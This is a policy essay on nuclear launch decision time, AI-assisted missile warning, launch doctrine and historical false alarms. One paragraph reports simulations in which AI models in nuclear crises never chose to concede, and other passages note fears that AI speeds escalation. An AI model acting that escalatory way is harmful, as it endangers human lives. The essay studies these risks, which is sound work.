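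In the example, the briefing takes as long as the assessment, but people who want to save time give it far less attention. The neuroscientist Moran Cerf, also quoted by The New World, says the book of strike options in the president's emergency briefcase is so thick that a president would be unlikely to read it in the time available. A good one-page summary could save the same three minutes as the software, but it would need careful design. Leaving out the option of waiting would not be worth the time saved. *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, by Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente, proposes putting "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page and in the same format as the strikes.

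Better communications would add less decision time, at least for silo-based missiles. If crews need one minute and the whole stage takes five, perhaps two or three minutes could be saved, and identity checks need some of that time. Reliable links also help indirectly, because a president who trusts that an order will get through on the first attempt can send it later, without leaving time to repeat it. Links between the participants in a conference also need to be reliable, since one dropped call could waste as much time as AI saves.

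No public timings show how much time a rehearsal or a shorter briefing would save, so both sides of the comparison are estimates. Even without exact figures, a planner can see that assessment is one of several places to save time. *At Munich Security Conference, World Leaders Experience Nuclear Crisis in VR*, from the disarmament group Global Zero, calls for more decision time chiefly through changes of doctrine, including an end to launch on warning.

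### Whether saved time becomes time to think

So far, every minute saved before the president joins the call has been counted as time for the president to think, but it could be used up in several other ways.

Staff might fill the time AI saves with more information. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, accepts that AI could help analysts get through growing volumes of satellite and radar data, but warns that more information does not necessarily lead to better decisions. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry about leaders who face more material than they can absorb. If AI cut three minutes from assessment but the briefing grew from eight minutes to eleven because there was more to show, leaders would gain no time to decide.

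Hays is more hopeful, suggesting that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and more certain, and so allow longer conferences among more decision-makers. This is a better argument than speed alone, because doubt about the data can take up much of any meeting. If everyone accepts by minute ten that the attack is real, they can use the rest of the call to decide how to respond. But the participants need good reason for their confidence, and hearing from more people may use up the extra minutes.

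Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that faster analysis would speed up the whole process, including the president's order. American officials have given them some grounds for this fear by promising both more time for leaders and faster decisions. Both are possible if machines do their part quickly and people then take longer over theirs, but organisations that prize speed sometimes pursue it past the point where it helps. Missile defence depends on speed because interceptors have to meet a warhead in flight, and Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported in September 2026 that the head of the planned American system wants to use AI to make decisions faster. Agahi notes that the US military's use of AI in the 2026 war against Iran greatly reduced the time needed to choose targets. This shows that an armed force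 can use saved time to act sooner, but not that a president under nuclear attack would hurry, since those commanders wanted to strike.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). This is an untested prediction about what Washington could do. American advocates say AI would give leaders more time to decide, while these researchers predict it could remove nearly all of that time. If leaders in Beijing believe the prediction, they have a reason to speed up their own procedures, whatever an American president intends to do with any time AI saves.

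Advocates can reply that software that finishes at minute seven does not oblige leaders to give an order at minute eight. The deadline depends on the missile's flight time and the state's doctrine, and AI changes neither. This seems right in principle for a single large attack, but a president watching a countdown may not feel free to use all the remaining time.

The reply is weaker for the days before an attack, when each side is reacting to the other's alerts and troop movements. Suppose each government takes six hours to analyse and answer the other's last move, so that together they make four moves a day. If AI cuts the six hours to two, a foreign minister who needs a day to arrange a call will make it after twelve moves instead of four. Either government could still pause, but it would have to believe that pausing was safe while its rival continued at the new speed. Slovic and Lin list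 faster escalation spirals among the dangers of present-day AI in this sort of crisis.

### Experiments against the clock

The best-known attempt to study how people use the few minutes they have to decide is Weiner and Kütt's simulation, the Nuclear Biscuit. (The "biscuit" is the card with the president's codes.) A participant wears a virtual-reality headset and plays the president. *A VR journey into the nuclear bunker offers chilling lessons* (D’Agostino, 2022) describes how an alarm sounds and an officer leads the participant to a secure facility, where a clock counts down from 15 minutes. Advisers report an incoming attack and ask for a decision before it destroys the American land-based missiles. Participants can talk to the advisers, who present three options for retaliation. The simulation ends when a military aide displays the launch codes.

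Weiner and Kütt collected data from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (SGS). They ran one experiment and two controlled observations. In *Testing the Assumptions of Decision Making in a Nuclear Crisis*, Weiner (2024) concluded that the results cast doubt on the assumption that a president would respond rationally.

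Most participants retaliated. In ISPR's *’15 minutes to save the world’*, Kütt said of the early results that the great majority had chosen one of the three options and "only very few decided not to respond". Riles later put the share who launched at two-thirds, and reported that people did so even after a warning that the alarm might be false. The two descriptions do not quite match, perhaps because they refer to different groups of participants or different ways of counting.

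Weiner said that participants wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. This gives advocates of AI some support, because better assessment might have provided some of the missing information. Weiner is unpersuaded that AI will solve the problem. In Weiner's account, participants fell back on familiar language and institutional habits and thought more about protecting military assets than about human survival. People with those priorities may well keep them when given ten minutes instead of seven.

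The simulation shows that people launch under time pressure, but it cannot show whether they would launch less often with three more minutes, because its published descriptions mention only one 15-minute countdown. Weiner and Kütt (2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*) deposited records of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards, which might still help. If those records show when each person decided, other researchers could check how many used the whole countdown and how many gave an order with minutes to spare, and so would gain little from extra time.

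There is more direct evidence that the wording of the options matters. Slovic and colleagues report that many members of the public choose not to launch when an experiment explicitly offers that choice. Without it, most pick some form of retaliation, even if it makes them deeply uneasy. The effect may be smaller in the White House, since a president has advisers and should have some preparation. But changing the card that lists the options needs no AI and takes no time from any other stage, which makes it harder to justify a costly system whose benefit is three minutes.

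There is still some theoretical reason to value those minutes. *Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) presents a formal model in which errors of perception grow with stress and bias and shrink with decision time, and deterrence is at risk once the errors pass a threshold. On this view, three minutes could matter greatly to a leader close to the threshold and hardly at all to one far from it. However, the model assumes that time reduces error, so it cannot be used as evidence for that claim.

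Two newer simulations involve AI. According to skyresearch's *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, the political scientist Kenneth Payne ran 21 crises between AI models, under two conditions that differed only in whether there was a deadline. No model ever chose to concede. Varying only the deadline isolates its effect on AI models, but a president could react quite differently. Pogrebna and Paul, in *towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision making*, used human participants. At a workshop on how human and machine biases interact, military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a prototype crisis simulation with uncertain information and AI-assisted inputs.

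It is unclear whether any study of human decision-makers has varied AI support and available time separately. AI could change decisions by giving people more time, by giving them advice, or both. If one group has AI and ten minutes while another has no AI and seven minutes, either the AI's advice or the extra time could explain a difference between them. Researchers would also need a group with ten minutes and no AI, to represent other ways of gaining time, and a group with AI and seven minutes. They would have to record when each participant gave an order as well as what it was, because people with AI and ten minutes might decide in four and leave the extra time unused.

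## Changing launch doctrine instead

AI might add minutes to a countdown, but the countdown exists only because a state plans to fire before incoming warheads land. A government can change that plan, or the forces behind it, without any new software. Five changes come up most often:

| Change | What happens in practice | Risk it mainly lowers | Time it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-out instead of launch on warning | Plans and drills no longer call for an order before impact | Launch on a false alarm | Hours or days, if leaders and communications survive |
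| Taking missiles off high alert | Crews store warheads separately or disable the missiles | Hasty, mistaken or unauthorised launch | Days to weeks if crews remove warheads |
| Fewer silo-based missiles | The state relies more on submarines and bombers | Pressure to fire missiles before losing them | None directly, but the main reason for the deadline goes |
| No-first-use pledge | Leaders promise to use nuclear weapons only in reply to nuclear attack | A rival's fear of a first strike | None during a reported attack |
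| Second official's consent | An order needs another person's approval | A rash or unlawful order | None during an attack; minutes or hours before a first strike |

### Waiting for the attack to land

In the 30-minute example, a president who wants to launch on warning has to decide by minute 25, because transmitting the order and launching take the last five minutes. Under ride-out, the president has no such deadline and can take hours or days after an attack to decide how to respond.

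Faster assessment is worth much less if the president has six hours to decide instead of seven minutes. Saving three minutes adds 43 per cent to a seven-minute deliberation but less than 1 per cent to a six-hour one. Quick warning would still help to get the president out of Washington and bombers off the ground. After an attack, software might help to establish who fired and which communication links still work. Sending up bombers on a false alarm is also easier to undo than launching missiles, because bombers can be recalled in flight (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2016).

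Current policy already lets an American president ride out an attack before responding, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Future of Life Institute likewise describes launch on warning as an option that the United States maintains but is not required to use. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the country does not depend on launching under attack for a credible response, and planners are instructed to keep reducing any pressure to do so. But the silo-based missiles stay on alert every day, which keeps prompt launch available. Adopting a ride-out doctrine would mean removing prompt launch from the war plans and no longer rehearsing it. In *Stabilizing Decisions*, Dvorkin (2015) proposed that the American and Russian presidents do this together.

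Giving up the option to launch on warning has a drawback. Christopher Ford, who later ran the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, surveyed the dispute in a paper for a conference on deterrence (Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*). His New Paradigms Forum piece, *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time*, describes defenders who mostly dislike launch on warning as a policy but want to keep the ability, because an attacker who cannot count on catching missiles in their silos has less reason to attack.

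One reply is that a state that adopts ride-out but leaves its missiles ready to fire keeps much of this deterrent effect, since an attacker could never be sure that a president would stick to the policy. But the same doubt would give a rival little reason to feel reassured. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and the analyst Tom Collina object to keeping the option to launch before an attack lands. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) sets out their argument that missiles a president must either launch or lose put pressure on the president to launch. They would end the option and take the silo-based missiles off alert.

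### A Soviet version of ride-out

The Soviet Union seems to have designed its command system to wait for an attack to land before retaliating. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019), a website run by the analyst Pavel Podvig, published two notes by Gennady Khromov, who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov wrote that the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If sensors indicated an attack, leaders could first issue a "preliminary command", which raised the forces' readiness and made a launch physically possible. It also authorised the military to retaliate if certain conditions held, including confirmed nuclear explosions and, probably, the loss of contact with the leadership.

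Soviet planners preferred to retaliate after an attack was over, partly because it gave them more time. In the early 1980s they added the ability to fire while the first warheads were still landing. This required missiles and electronics that could withstand nearby nuclear blasts. Khromov said the programme cost as much as building the hardened silos of the early 1970s.

Podvig infers that the 1983 Soviet satellite error was less dangerous than people usually believe, because nobody would have launched on that alert alone. The evidence is one insider's account, although Podvig found nothing in other Soviet records to contradict it. This account conflicts with a common Western assumption. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015), for example, treats launch on warning as one of three standard Cold War options that neither country has dropped. The Soviet arrangement also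 carried its own risk, because leaders who issued the preliminary command would have delegated conditional authority to fire before anyone had confirmed the attack.

Russia's current practice is uncertain. Vladimir Putin has described a scenario that sounds like launch on warning. Podvig is sceptical that this is Russia's practice, because better radars and satellites have not changed the geography that leaves Moscow so little time.

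### Missiles in silos

A state that rides out an attack may lose most of its silo-based missiles, since they cannot move and its rivals know where they are. The obvious objection to a ride-out policy is that it invites an attack on these missiles. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, argued similarly in 1998 that de-alerting would make a first strike more valuable to an opponent.

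In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) estimated in reply that Russia would have needed 943 warheads to attack the American nuclear forces of the time, more than the 893 it had on alert. An attacker would use about two warheads on each silo, and nearly all the American silos held a missile with only one warhead. The submarines at sea could still retaliate. A 2012 Pentagon report, which they quote, concluded that even a much larger Russian arsenal would have "little to no effect" on America's ability to strike back, mainly because of those submarines. The figures are old and leave out China's growing arsenal. The argument also depends heavily on the submarines, because without them, losing the silos could mean losing most of the force that is ready to retaliate.

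In 2012, Russia's alert missiles carried an average of 5.6 warheads each, compared with 2.1 for American ones, so an attacker could destroy several Russian warheads with each of its own. But a Russian missile that survived could also do far more damage. Podvig, quoted by romeosquared.eu (2021), argues that silo-based missiles with several warheads can improve crisis stability if their owner plans to use them only for retaliation.

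The United States could also retire its silo-based missiles. General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, backed a proposal in 2012 to eliminate them. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, told Congress that a prompt missile gives a president "the most time to consider options". If a missile must launch before an attack arrives, the president can indeed delay the order longer when it needs two minutes to fire than when it needs an hour. A submarine at sea takes longer to fire, about 15 minutes after the order according to Knight-Boyle, but it doesn't have to launch before the attack arrives, so the president can wait until the next day to give the order.

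Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear strategy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that launching on warning matters mainly in a surprise attack. In a crisis, the United States would send more submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so it would still have many weapons if it lost its silos. This weakens the case for launch on warning, especially if surprise attacks are unlikely. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, considers a regional nuclear war a greater danger than a sudden mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). Knight-Boyle cautions, however, that a rival could mistake the dispersal of submarines and bombers for preparations to attack.

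### Taking missiles off alert

De-alerting goes further than ride-out because it changes the weapons as well as the plan. American silo-based missiles can leave about two minutes after their crews receive an order. If crews removed the warheads and stored them at a monitored central site, as Kristensen and McKinzie propose, restoring the missiles would take days to weeks. No president could then fire them in response to a false alarm. By contrast, the 1990s agreements to aim missiles at the open ocean delay a launch very little, because crews can reload the real targets within minutes.

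States have already done much of this. President George H. W. Bush took all American strategic bombers off alert in September 1991 and ordered short-range nuclear weapons off ships, without waiting for a treaty, and Moscow followed with steps of its own. In 1998 Britain announced that its submarine on patrol would normally need days of notice to fire instead of minutes. NATO lengthened the preparation time for its nuclear-capable aircraft in Europe to weeks in 1995 and to months in 2002. Kristensen and McKinzie found that none of these steps was destabilising. This is better evidence than a thought experiment, but the steps came in an unusually calm period and mostly did not apply to the fastest missiles.

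Weaver raises a practical difficulty with de-alerting the Minuteman, the current American silo-based missile. Its guidance system was designed to run continuously, and when crews switch it off for maintenance, it fairly often fails to restart. A government that de-alerted the whole force could not be sure how many missiles would restart or when. This is a good reason not to switch off hundreds of Minutemen at once, but a weaker reason to reject de-alerting permanently, since engineers could design a replacement that tolerates being off.

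Most official objections to de-alerting concern a race to restore alert. If two states that have de-alerted get into a confrontation, each sees the other putting warheads back on its missiles, and whichever finishes first can strike while the other is still exposed. The Pentagon gave this reason when it rejected de-alerting in 1999, and the Obama administration's nuclear review repeated it in 2010. Weaver thinks keeping missiles on constant alert is more stable.

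Kristensen and McKinzie call the objection that de-alerting could lead to a re-alerting race a straw man, because such a race can already happen. The United States and Russia already plan to arm bombers, send out submarines and load extra warheads in a crisis. Hoover Press' *Reykjavik Revisited* likewise describes current forces as the ones prone to "break-neck re-alerting". On this view, a race that took three months would be better than one that took three hours. Today's forces are therefore not a safe baseline, but de-alerting more weapons could still make such a race worse.

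They also modelled the race to restore missiles, using two countries that each have ten silo-based missiles with ten warheads apiece. One country restores its missiles first and fires two of them, aiming two warheads at each of the other's silos. If each silo has a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of destroying all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 per cent. The attacker therefore runs a risk of about 40 per cent that at least one missile survives and destroys ten of its cities.

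Kristensen and McKinzie consider that risk unacceptable, as it surely would be for a leader deciding in peacetime whether to start a war, but a leader who fears an attack may reason differently. Suppose losing ten cities counts as 100 units of damage, and the leader is sure of losing them if the other side strikes first. Striking first cuts the expected loss to 40. In the model of first strikes set out earlier, *F*/*S* is then 0.4, and striking first makes sense to anyone who puts the chance of an attack above 40 per cent. If each side also has a submarine at sea that can destroy the same ten cities, the loss is 100 whoever strikes first, and the threshold rises to 100 per cent. Secure submarines therefore remove most of the danger that remains in this model.

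For the real arsenals of 2012, the two analysts relied less on submarines. They calculated that if both countries had taken everything off alert, an average of 37 Russian and 88 American silo-based warheads would have survived a surprise attack. Using a Pentagon computer code, they found that 37 Russian warheads on American cities could cause more than 115 million casualties. The warhead survival rates depend on estimates of each side's missile accuracy and assume that each silo's fate is independent of the others. Better accuracy, or a fault common to all the attacking missiles, would change the odds of survival a lot.

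Verification is harder to settle. Ted Warner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told Congress in 1999 that many de-alerting measures are impossible to verify, and that the verifiable ones, such as removing warheads, are the most likely to set off a race. Kristensen and McKinzie suggest first de-alerting two thirds of the American silo-based missiles and one ageing Russian type, and using that phase to build up inspections. This would cut American alert warheads from 921 to 660 and Russian ones from 893 to 700. It would give inspectors some practice but might not make a mistaken launch less likely. Podvig argued in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch* (2006) that even a cut to about 500 alert warheads each would not help, because Russia's forces would be just as vulnerable to a first strike as before. According to a summary of the Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Nuclear Shadow*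 (2003) seminar, RAND studied ten options, including both partial and complete reductions in launch readiness.

### Promising not to go first

A no-first-use pledge is meant to make a rival think an attack is less likely, so that the rival feels less need to fire early. A state can make the pledge without changing its weapons or how quickly it can launch them. The pledge does little about false alarms, since a leader who launches on a false warning believes the other side has already launched. A state can therefore promise no first use and still plan to launch on warning.

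Declarations alone have a poor record of reassuring other states. Western governments doubted Soviet no-first-use statements in the 1970s and 1980s, and many observers read Russia's 1993 military doctrine as dropping the policy. Some American officials now assume that China has abandoned its long-standing no-first-use pledge. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) calls such worst-case readings possible but not necessarily the most likely.

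A state can make its pledge more believable by giving up the forces and plans it would need for a first strike. For the United States, that would mainly mean dropping "damage limitation", the requirement to be able to destroy most of an enemy's nuclear forces before they launch. In the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), Daryl Kimball and Xiaodon Liang argue that this requirement makes war more likely by giving Russia and China a reason to fire sooner in a crisis. Secure submarines also help, because a government that can always retaliate loses less by giving up the ability to strike first.

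A no-first-use pledge might make an ally that fears a conventional invasion feel less safe, even if every American submarine were invulnerable. The Department of Defense holds that American nuclear forces persuade allies that they do not need nuclear weapons of their own, and it reserves a narrow role for those forces in deterring some non-nuclear attacks. Kimball and Liang counter that American first use would itself put front-line allies in grave danger. Which argument an ally finds persuasive probably depends on how well it could defend itself without nuclear weapons.

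### Requiring a second person to agree

Since 1948, American policy has left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president alone. Worried officials have twice tried to add an informal check. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told officers to consult him or Henry Kissinger if Richard Nixon ordered a launch, and around January 2021 General Mark Milley asked to be told of any such order from Donald Trump. Knight-Boyle points out that subordinates had no duty to comply with either request.

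In 2017, the national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defence secretary to certify that a launch order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack". Representative Scott Peters introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first strike is valid and legal. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and require congressional approval for a first strike.

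These checks would slow down a president who wanted to start a nuclear war, when there is usually no deadline. They would give the president no more time to decide during a reported attack, because they exempt retaliation. If they did cover retaliation, finding and persuading a second person would use up minutes the president needs.

Knight-Boyle is sceptical of requiring a second official's consent. A veto for an unelected official may be unconstitutional, a defence secretary chosen by the president may be a weak check, and the second official could be dead or unreachable when needed. Betts and Waxman partly address the last problem by letting each official name a stand-in. Establishing when an attack has begun is harder, and a president could escape the rule by claiming that one was imminent.

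Other nuclear powers have shared this authority. Podvig says the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone, and Cunningham (2023), in *The Unknowns About China’s Nuclear Modernization Program*, reports that members of two senior Chinese bodies, the Politburo Standing Committee and the Central Military Commission, must agree before China puts its nuclear weapons on alert or fires them. Both countries planned mainly to retaliate after an attack, and this is probably connected to their shared authority, because a committee is much easier to fit into a plan that allows hours than into one that allows minutes.

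### China's move towards launch on warning

China may be giving up some of that time. In 2016, the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that China kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which left its forces completely off alert. But according to Erickson's (2025) summary of the Pentagon's December 2025 report on the Chinese military, China can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and pass on the alert in three to four minutes, and it has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. China also fired several missiles in quick succession in December 2024, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch from many silos at once (The Washington Times, 2025).

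The Pentagon was more cautious than some headlines, judging that China "probably made progress" towards what it calls an early warning counterstrike, according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*. In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, Logan and Saunders (2025) find that China has the sensors, short-notice missiles and fast command system needed for a basic version, but they do not think it has made the shift yet. Most of this evidence comes from the American government or research it funds, and it is stronger on equipment than on intentions.

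China also shows how a state can turn to AI instead of a slower procedure. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, by Richter and Tom, reviews Chinese military and technical writing on false alarms and finds mostly technical remedies. Several Chinese analysts hope that AI will separate real from false warnings and give leaders more time. Richter and Tom found few proposals for political or procedural checks, and one research director was praised for removing security steps that slowed down command. If AI gives Beijing enough confidence to launch on warning, China's leaders could have less time to decide than they had under ride-out, even if the software works as intended.

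### American policy in 2026

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* that the Pentagon is reviewing its nuclear strategy but will not issue a full posture review. Colby reportedly wants to put less weight on damage limitation, which could ease the fears that push rivals towards early launch. But the change may be modest. The analyst Ankit Panda told Breaking Defense (2026) that the United States would still be able to limit damage in a war with either Russia or China, and would only put off the problem of fighting both at once.

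Colby also wants more options for regional nuclear war. Liang and Flatoff (2026) object that the new emphasis on limited nuclear war comes with no reassurance about first use. None of these accounts mentions a plan to end launch on warning or the alert status of silo-based missiles, so an official designing a warning system today has to assume that both will continue for some time.

### Holding doctrine to the same standard as AI

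Advocates of doctrinal change also rely mostly on argument. Kristensen and McKinzie reviewed many studies on de-alerting and found that nearly all were narratives. Almost none analysed the crises that opponents warn about, and as far as they could tell, those that did were secret. The American and British governments never published the analysis behind their objections. The supporters' best calculations come from Kristensen and McKinzie and cover a few simple scenarios.

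The four premises that AI's proponents need also apply to ride-out. Ride-out has a clear advantage on the first, that the change improves some function, because it adds time almost by definition, while AI adds time only if assessment is the bottleneck. The second, that the gain persists when people are making the decisions, is less certain. In the Nuclear Biscuit simulation most participants launched, and a real president could do the same under a ride-out policy if the missiles were still ready to fire. Physical de-alerting is more reliable in this respect because it does not depend on the president's self-restraint.

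Rivals' reactions to a change in doctrine are as hard to predict as their reactions to AI. Moscow's response to the steps of 1991 was friendly, but relations were already improving, so it does not show how a hostile government would respond now. On the last premise, that no alternative does better, supporters of ride-out and de-alerting have rarely compared these policies with AI or better sensors. An inexpensive first test would be to rerun Weiner and Kütt's simulation, tell half the participants that submarines will still be able to retaliate the next day, and count how many then choose to wait.

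## False alarms and missed attacks

A policy of waiting for an attack to land before responding makes false alarms less dangerous but not less frequent, so more accurate warning is useful under any doctrine. The evidence for machine learning is also stronger in missile warning than elsewhere in nuclear command, because satellites have recorded many real launches that software can learn from.

A warning system can raise a false alarm, reporting an attack when there is none, or it can miss a real attack. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. Sensors pick up heat, movement and radar echoes, and someone has to decide how closely these must resemble a missile before the system raises an alarm. For example, software might score each signal from 0 to 100. If it raised an alarm at 60 or above, it would miss few missiles, but an oil-well fire or a sunlit cloud would sometimes score 65 and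 trigger a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 80 would prevent those false alarms, but the system would also miss a real missile that scored 75 because cloud hid it at first. To reduce both errors together, engineers need to distinguish missiles from other signals more clearly, for instance with a sharper sensor or a better classifier (the software that sorts signals into types).

Governments differ in which error they fear. Studies of China suggest that it worries about missing an attack and therefore wants better warning, according to *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A state that sets its warning systems to catch every attack should expect more false alarms.

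### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado and at two other command centres showed a Soviet missile attack. Ten interceptor jets took off from three bases in the United States and Canada, and missile bases went on low-level alert, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*. Officers contacted the radar sites, which saw no missiles, and after six minutes the satellites had not confirmed an attack either. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, some officers doubted the warning from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to this episode. He was about to ring President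 Carter when the warning proved false.

According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the false alarm occurred while engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. Many accounts instead blame a technician who loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

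Seven months later, a single faulty computer chip caused incidents on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that the command posts did not always show the same number of missiles. Officers convened a conference, checked the raw sensor data and found that nobody had launched anything.

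NORAD fixed the faults with ordinary engineering. It built a separate site for developing and testing software, so that test data could no longer enter the live system. It also changed the format of the line-check messages and began checking outgoing messages for errors, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a review by GAO, the US Congress's spending watchdog. In its full report, GAO (1981) blamed poor management and unsuitable computers for wider weaknesses in the system, and expected NORAD to replace the computers by the late 1980s.

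On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new system. Ground radars did not confirm the launches.

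The Soviet satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space. On that date, close to the autumn equinox, sunlight reflected off high clouds into the sensor. Engineers later added a cross-check against a satellite in a different orbit. Hruby and Miller describe a Russian system that sends the leadership an automatic warning but still lets the duty officer argue, on a separate channel, that it is a mistake.

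A machine-learning classifier would have done little to prevent the American false alarms, because the sensors were working and the faults were in the computers downstream. It might have helped in 1983, since such software is good at distinguishing things like a sunlit cloud and a rocket flame. But the satellites were new, and their operators had few recordings made from that orbit around an equinox to train it on.

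Agahi also suggests using AI to look for odd patterns in sensor readings that point to a broken instrument. A similar tool for warning messages could have caught the 1980 fault, but so could a simple rule that flagged when two command posts showed different numbers.

### Why most warnings would be false

Even an accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the effect is. The chance that a warning is real equals

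*p* × *h* / (*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the chance of an attack before the warning (the "prior"), *h* is the share of attacks that the sensor detects and *f* is the share of quiet occasions on which it raises a false alarm.

The real values are secret or unknown, so these figures are invented. Suppose an attack occurs on 1 in 10,000 occasions (*p*), and the sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks (*h*) and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other occasions (*f*). Over a million occasions, there would be 100 attacks and 999,900 occasions without one. The sensor would detect 99 of the attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms, so a warning would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

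| Warning system | Attacks detected, out of 100 | False alarms | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 9,999 | About 1% |
| One sensor with half the false alarms | 99 | 5,000 | About 2% |
| One sensor with 80% fewer false alarms | 99 | 2,000 | About 5% |
| Two sensors that must agree, fully independent | 98 | 100 | About 50% |
| Two sensors that must agree, the second repeating 30% of the first one's false alarms | 98 | 3,000 | About 3% |
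| Two independent sensors that must agree, each with half the false alarms | 98 | 25 | About 80% |

A second sensor whose errors are independent of the first one's removes 99 per cent of the false alarms. To match it, a better classifier on a single sensor would have to remove the same share without missing more attacks. But the second sensor loses most of its value if the two tend to fail together. If it repeats 30 per cent of the first one's false alarms, 3,000 out of 10,000 remain, while a classifier that removes 80 per cent leaves 2,000. With these numbers, the two options break even at an overlap of 20 per cent. A planner choosing between them would therefore need to know how often existing sensors are wrong at the same time, which may be hard to establish because joint errors are rare.

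Requiring both sensors to agree also increases the number of missed attacks. Each sensor misses 1 per cent of attacks, so the pair misses about 2 per cent if their misses are independent. If a government instead sounded the alarm when either sensor detected something, it would miss only 1 attack in 10,000 but have nearly twice as many false alarms as with one sensor. Missed attacks matter most when the attack is small, because the sensors have several hundred chances to detect a salvo of several hundred missiles.

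The result depends heavily on the prior. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100. With the same sensors, a warning from one would then have a 50 per cent chance of being real, and agreement between two independent sensors would raise this to 99 per cent. The officers of 1979 were right to consider the calm political situation, and the same test data would have been much more convincing during a confrontation. Frightened leaders can also set the prior too high, and better sensors will not correct that.

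### Independent sensors and a single model

The United States requires two kinds of sensor to agree before an alert goes to the command centres, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. Infrared satellites and ground radars are largely independent because they measure different things. Sunlight on a cloud can fool an infrared sensor but does not look like a missile to a radar. In 1960 an American radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for dozens of Soviet missiles, but the moon gives off no hot exhaust for an infrared satellite to detect.

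Saltini and colleagues expect AI to merge the data from such sensors, reducing false alarms and confirming threats faster. The statistical argument for this is good. A rule that both sensors must agree wastes information because it treats a clear radar track with a faint heat signal as no detection. Software that weighs the strength of both signals could miss fewer attacks without raising more false alarms, but to do this well it must have learned how the sensors' errors are correlated.

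A single model also gives the sensors a shared point of failure. If a gap in its training data makes it misinterpret an unusual event, it may misinterpret the radar and infrared data in the same way, and officers will see one confident answer instead of the two separate ones they used to see. In the table, this moves the system from the row with full independence towards the row with 30 per cent overlap.

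In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin argues that an AI merging all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of 1979 for a real one. A realistic exercise supplies all the data one would expect from a real attack, so only someone who looks beyond the sensor data can tell the difference. Lin assumes that the AI would have received simulated data for every sensor. A model with direct links to the radar sites could have detected that they were reporting nothing, as the officers did. Whether merging helps or harms in such a case depends largely on whether the AI receives data directly from the sensors. Software trained on simulated attacks might also learn to classify exercise data like that of 1979 as a real attack.

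Designers can preserve much of the sensors' independence by using a separate model for each sensor and comparing the results with a simple rule. The models should also have different training data, since two models trained on the same archive may share its gaps. Officers need a way to reach the radar crews without going through the software.

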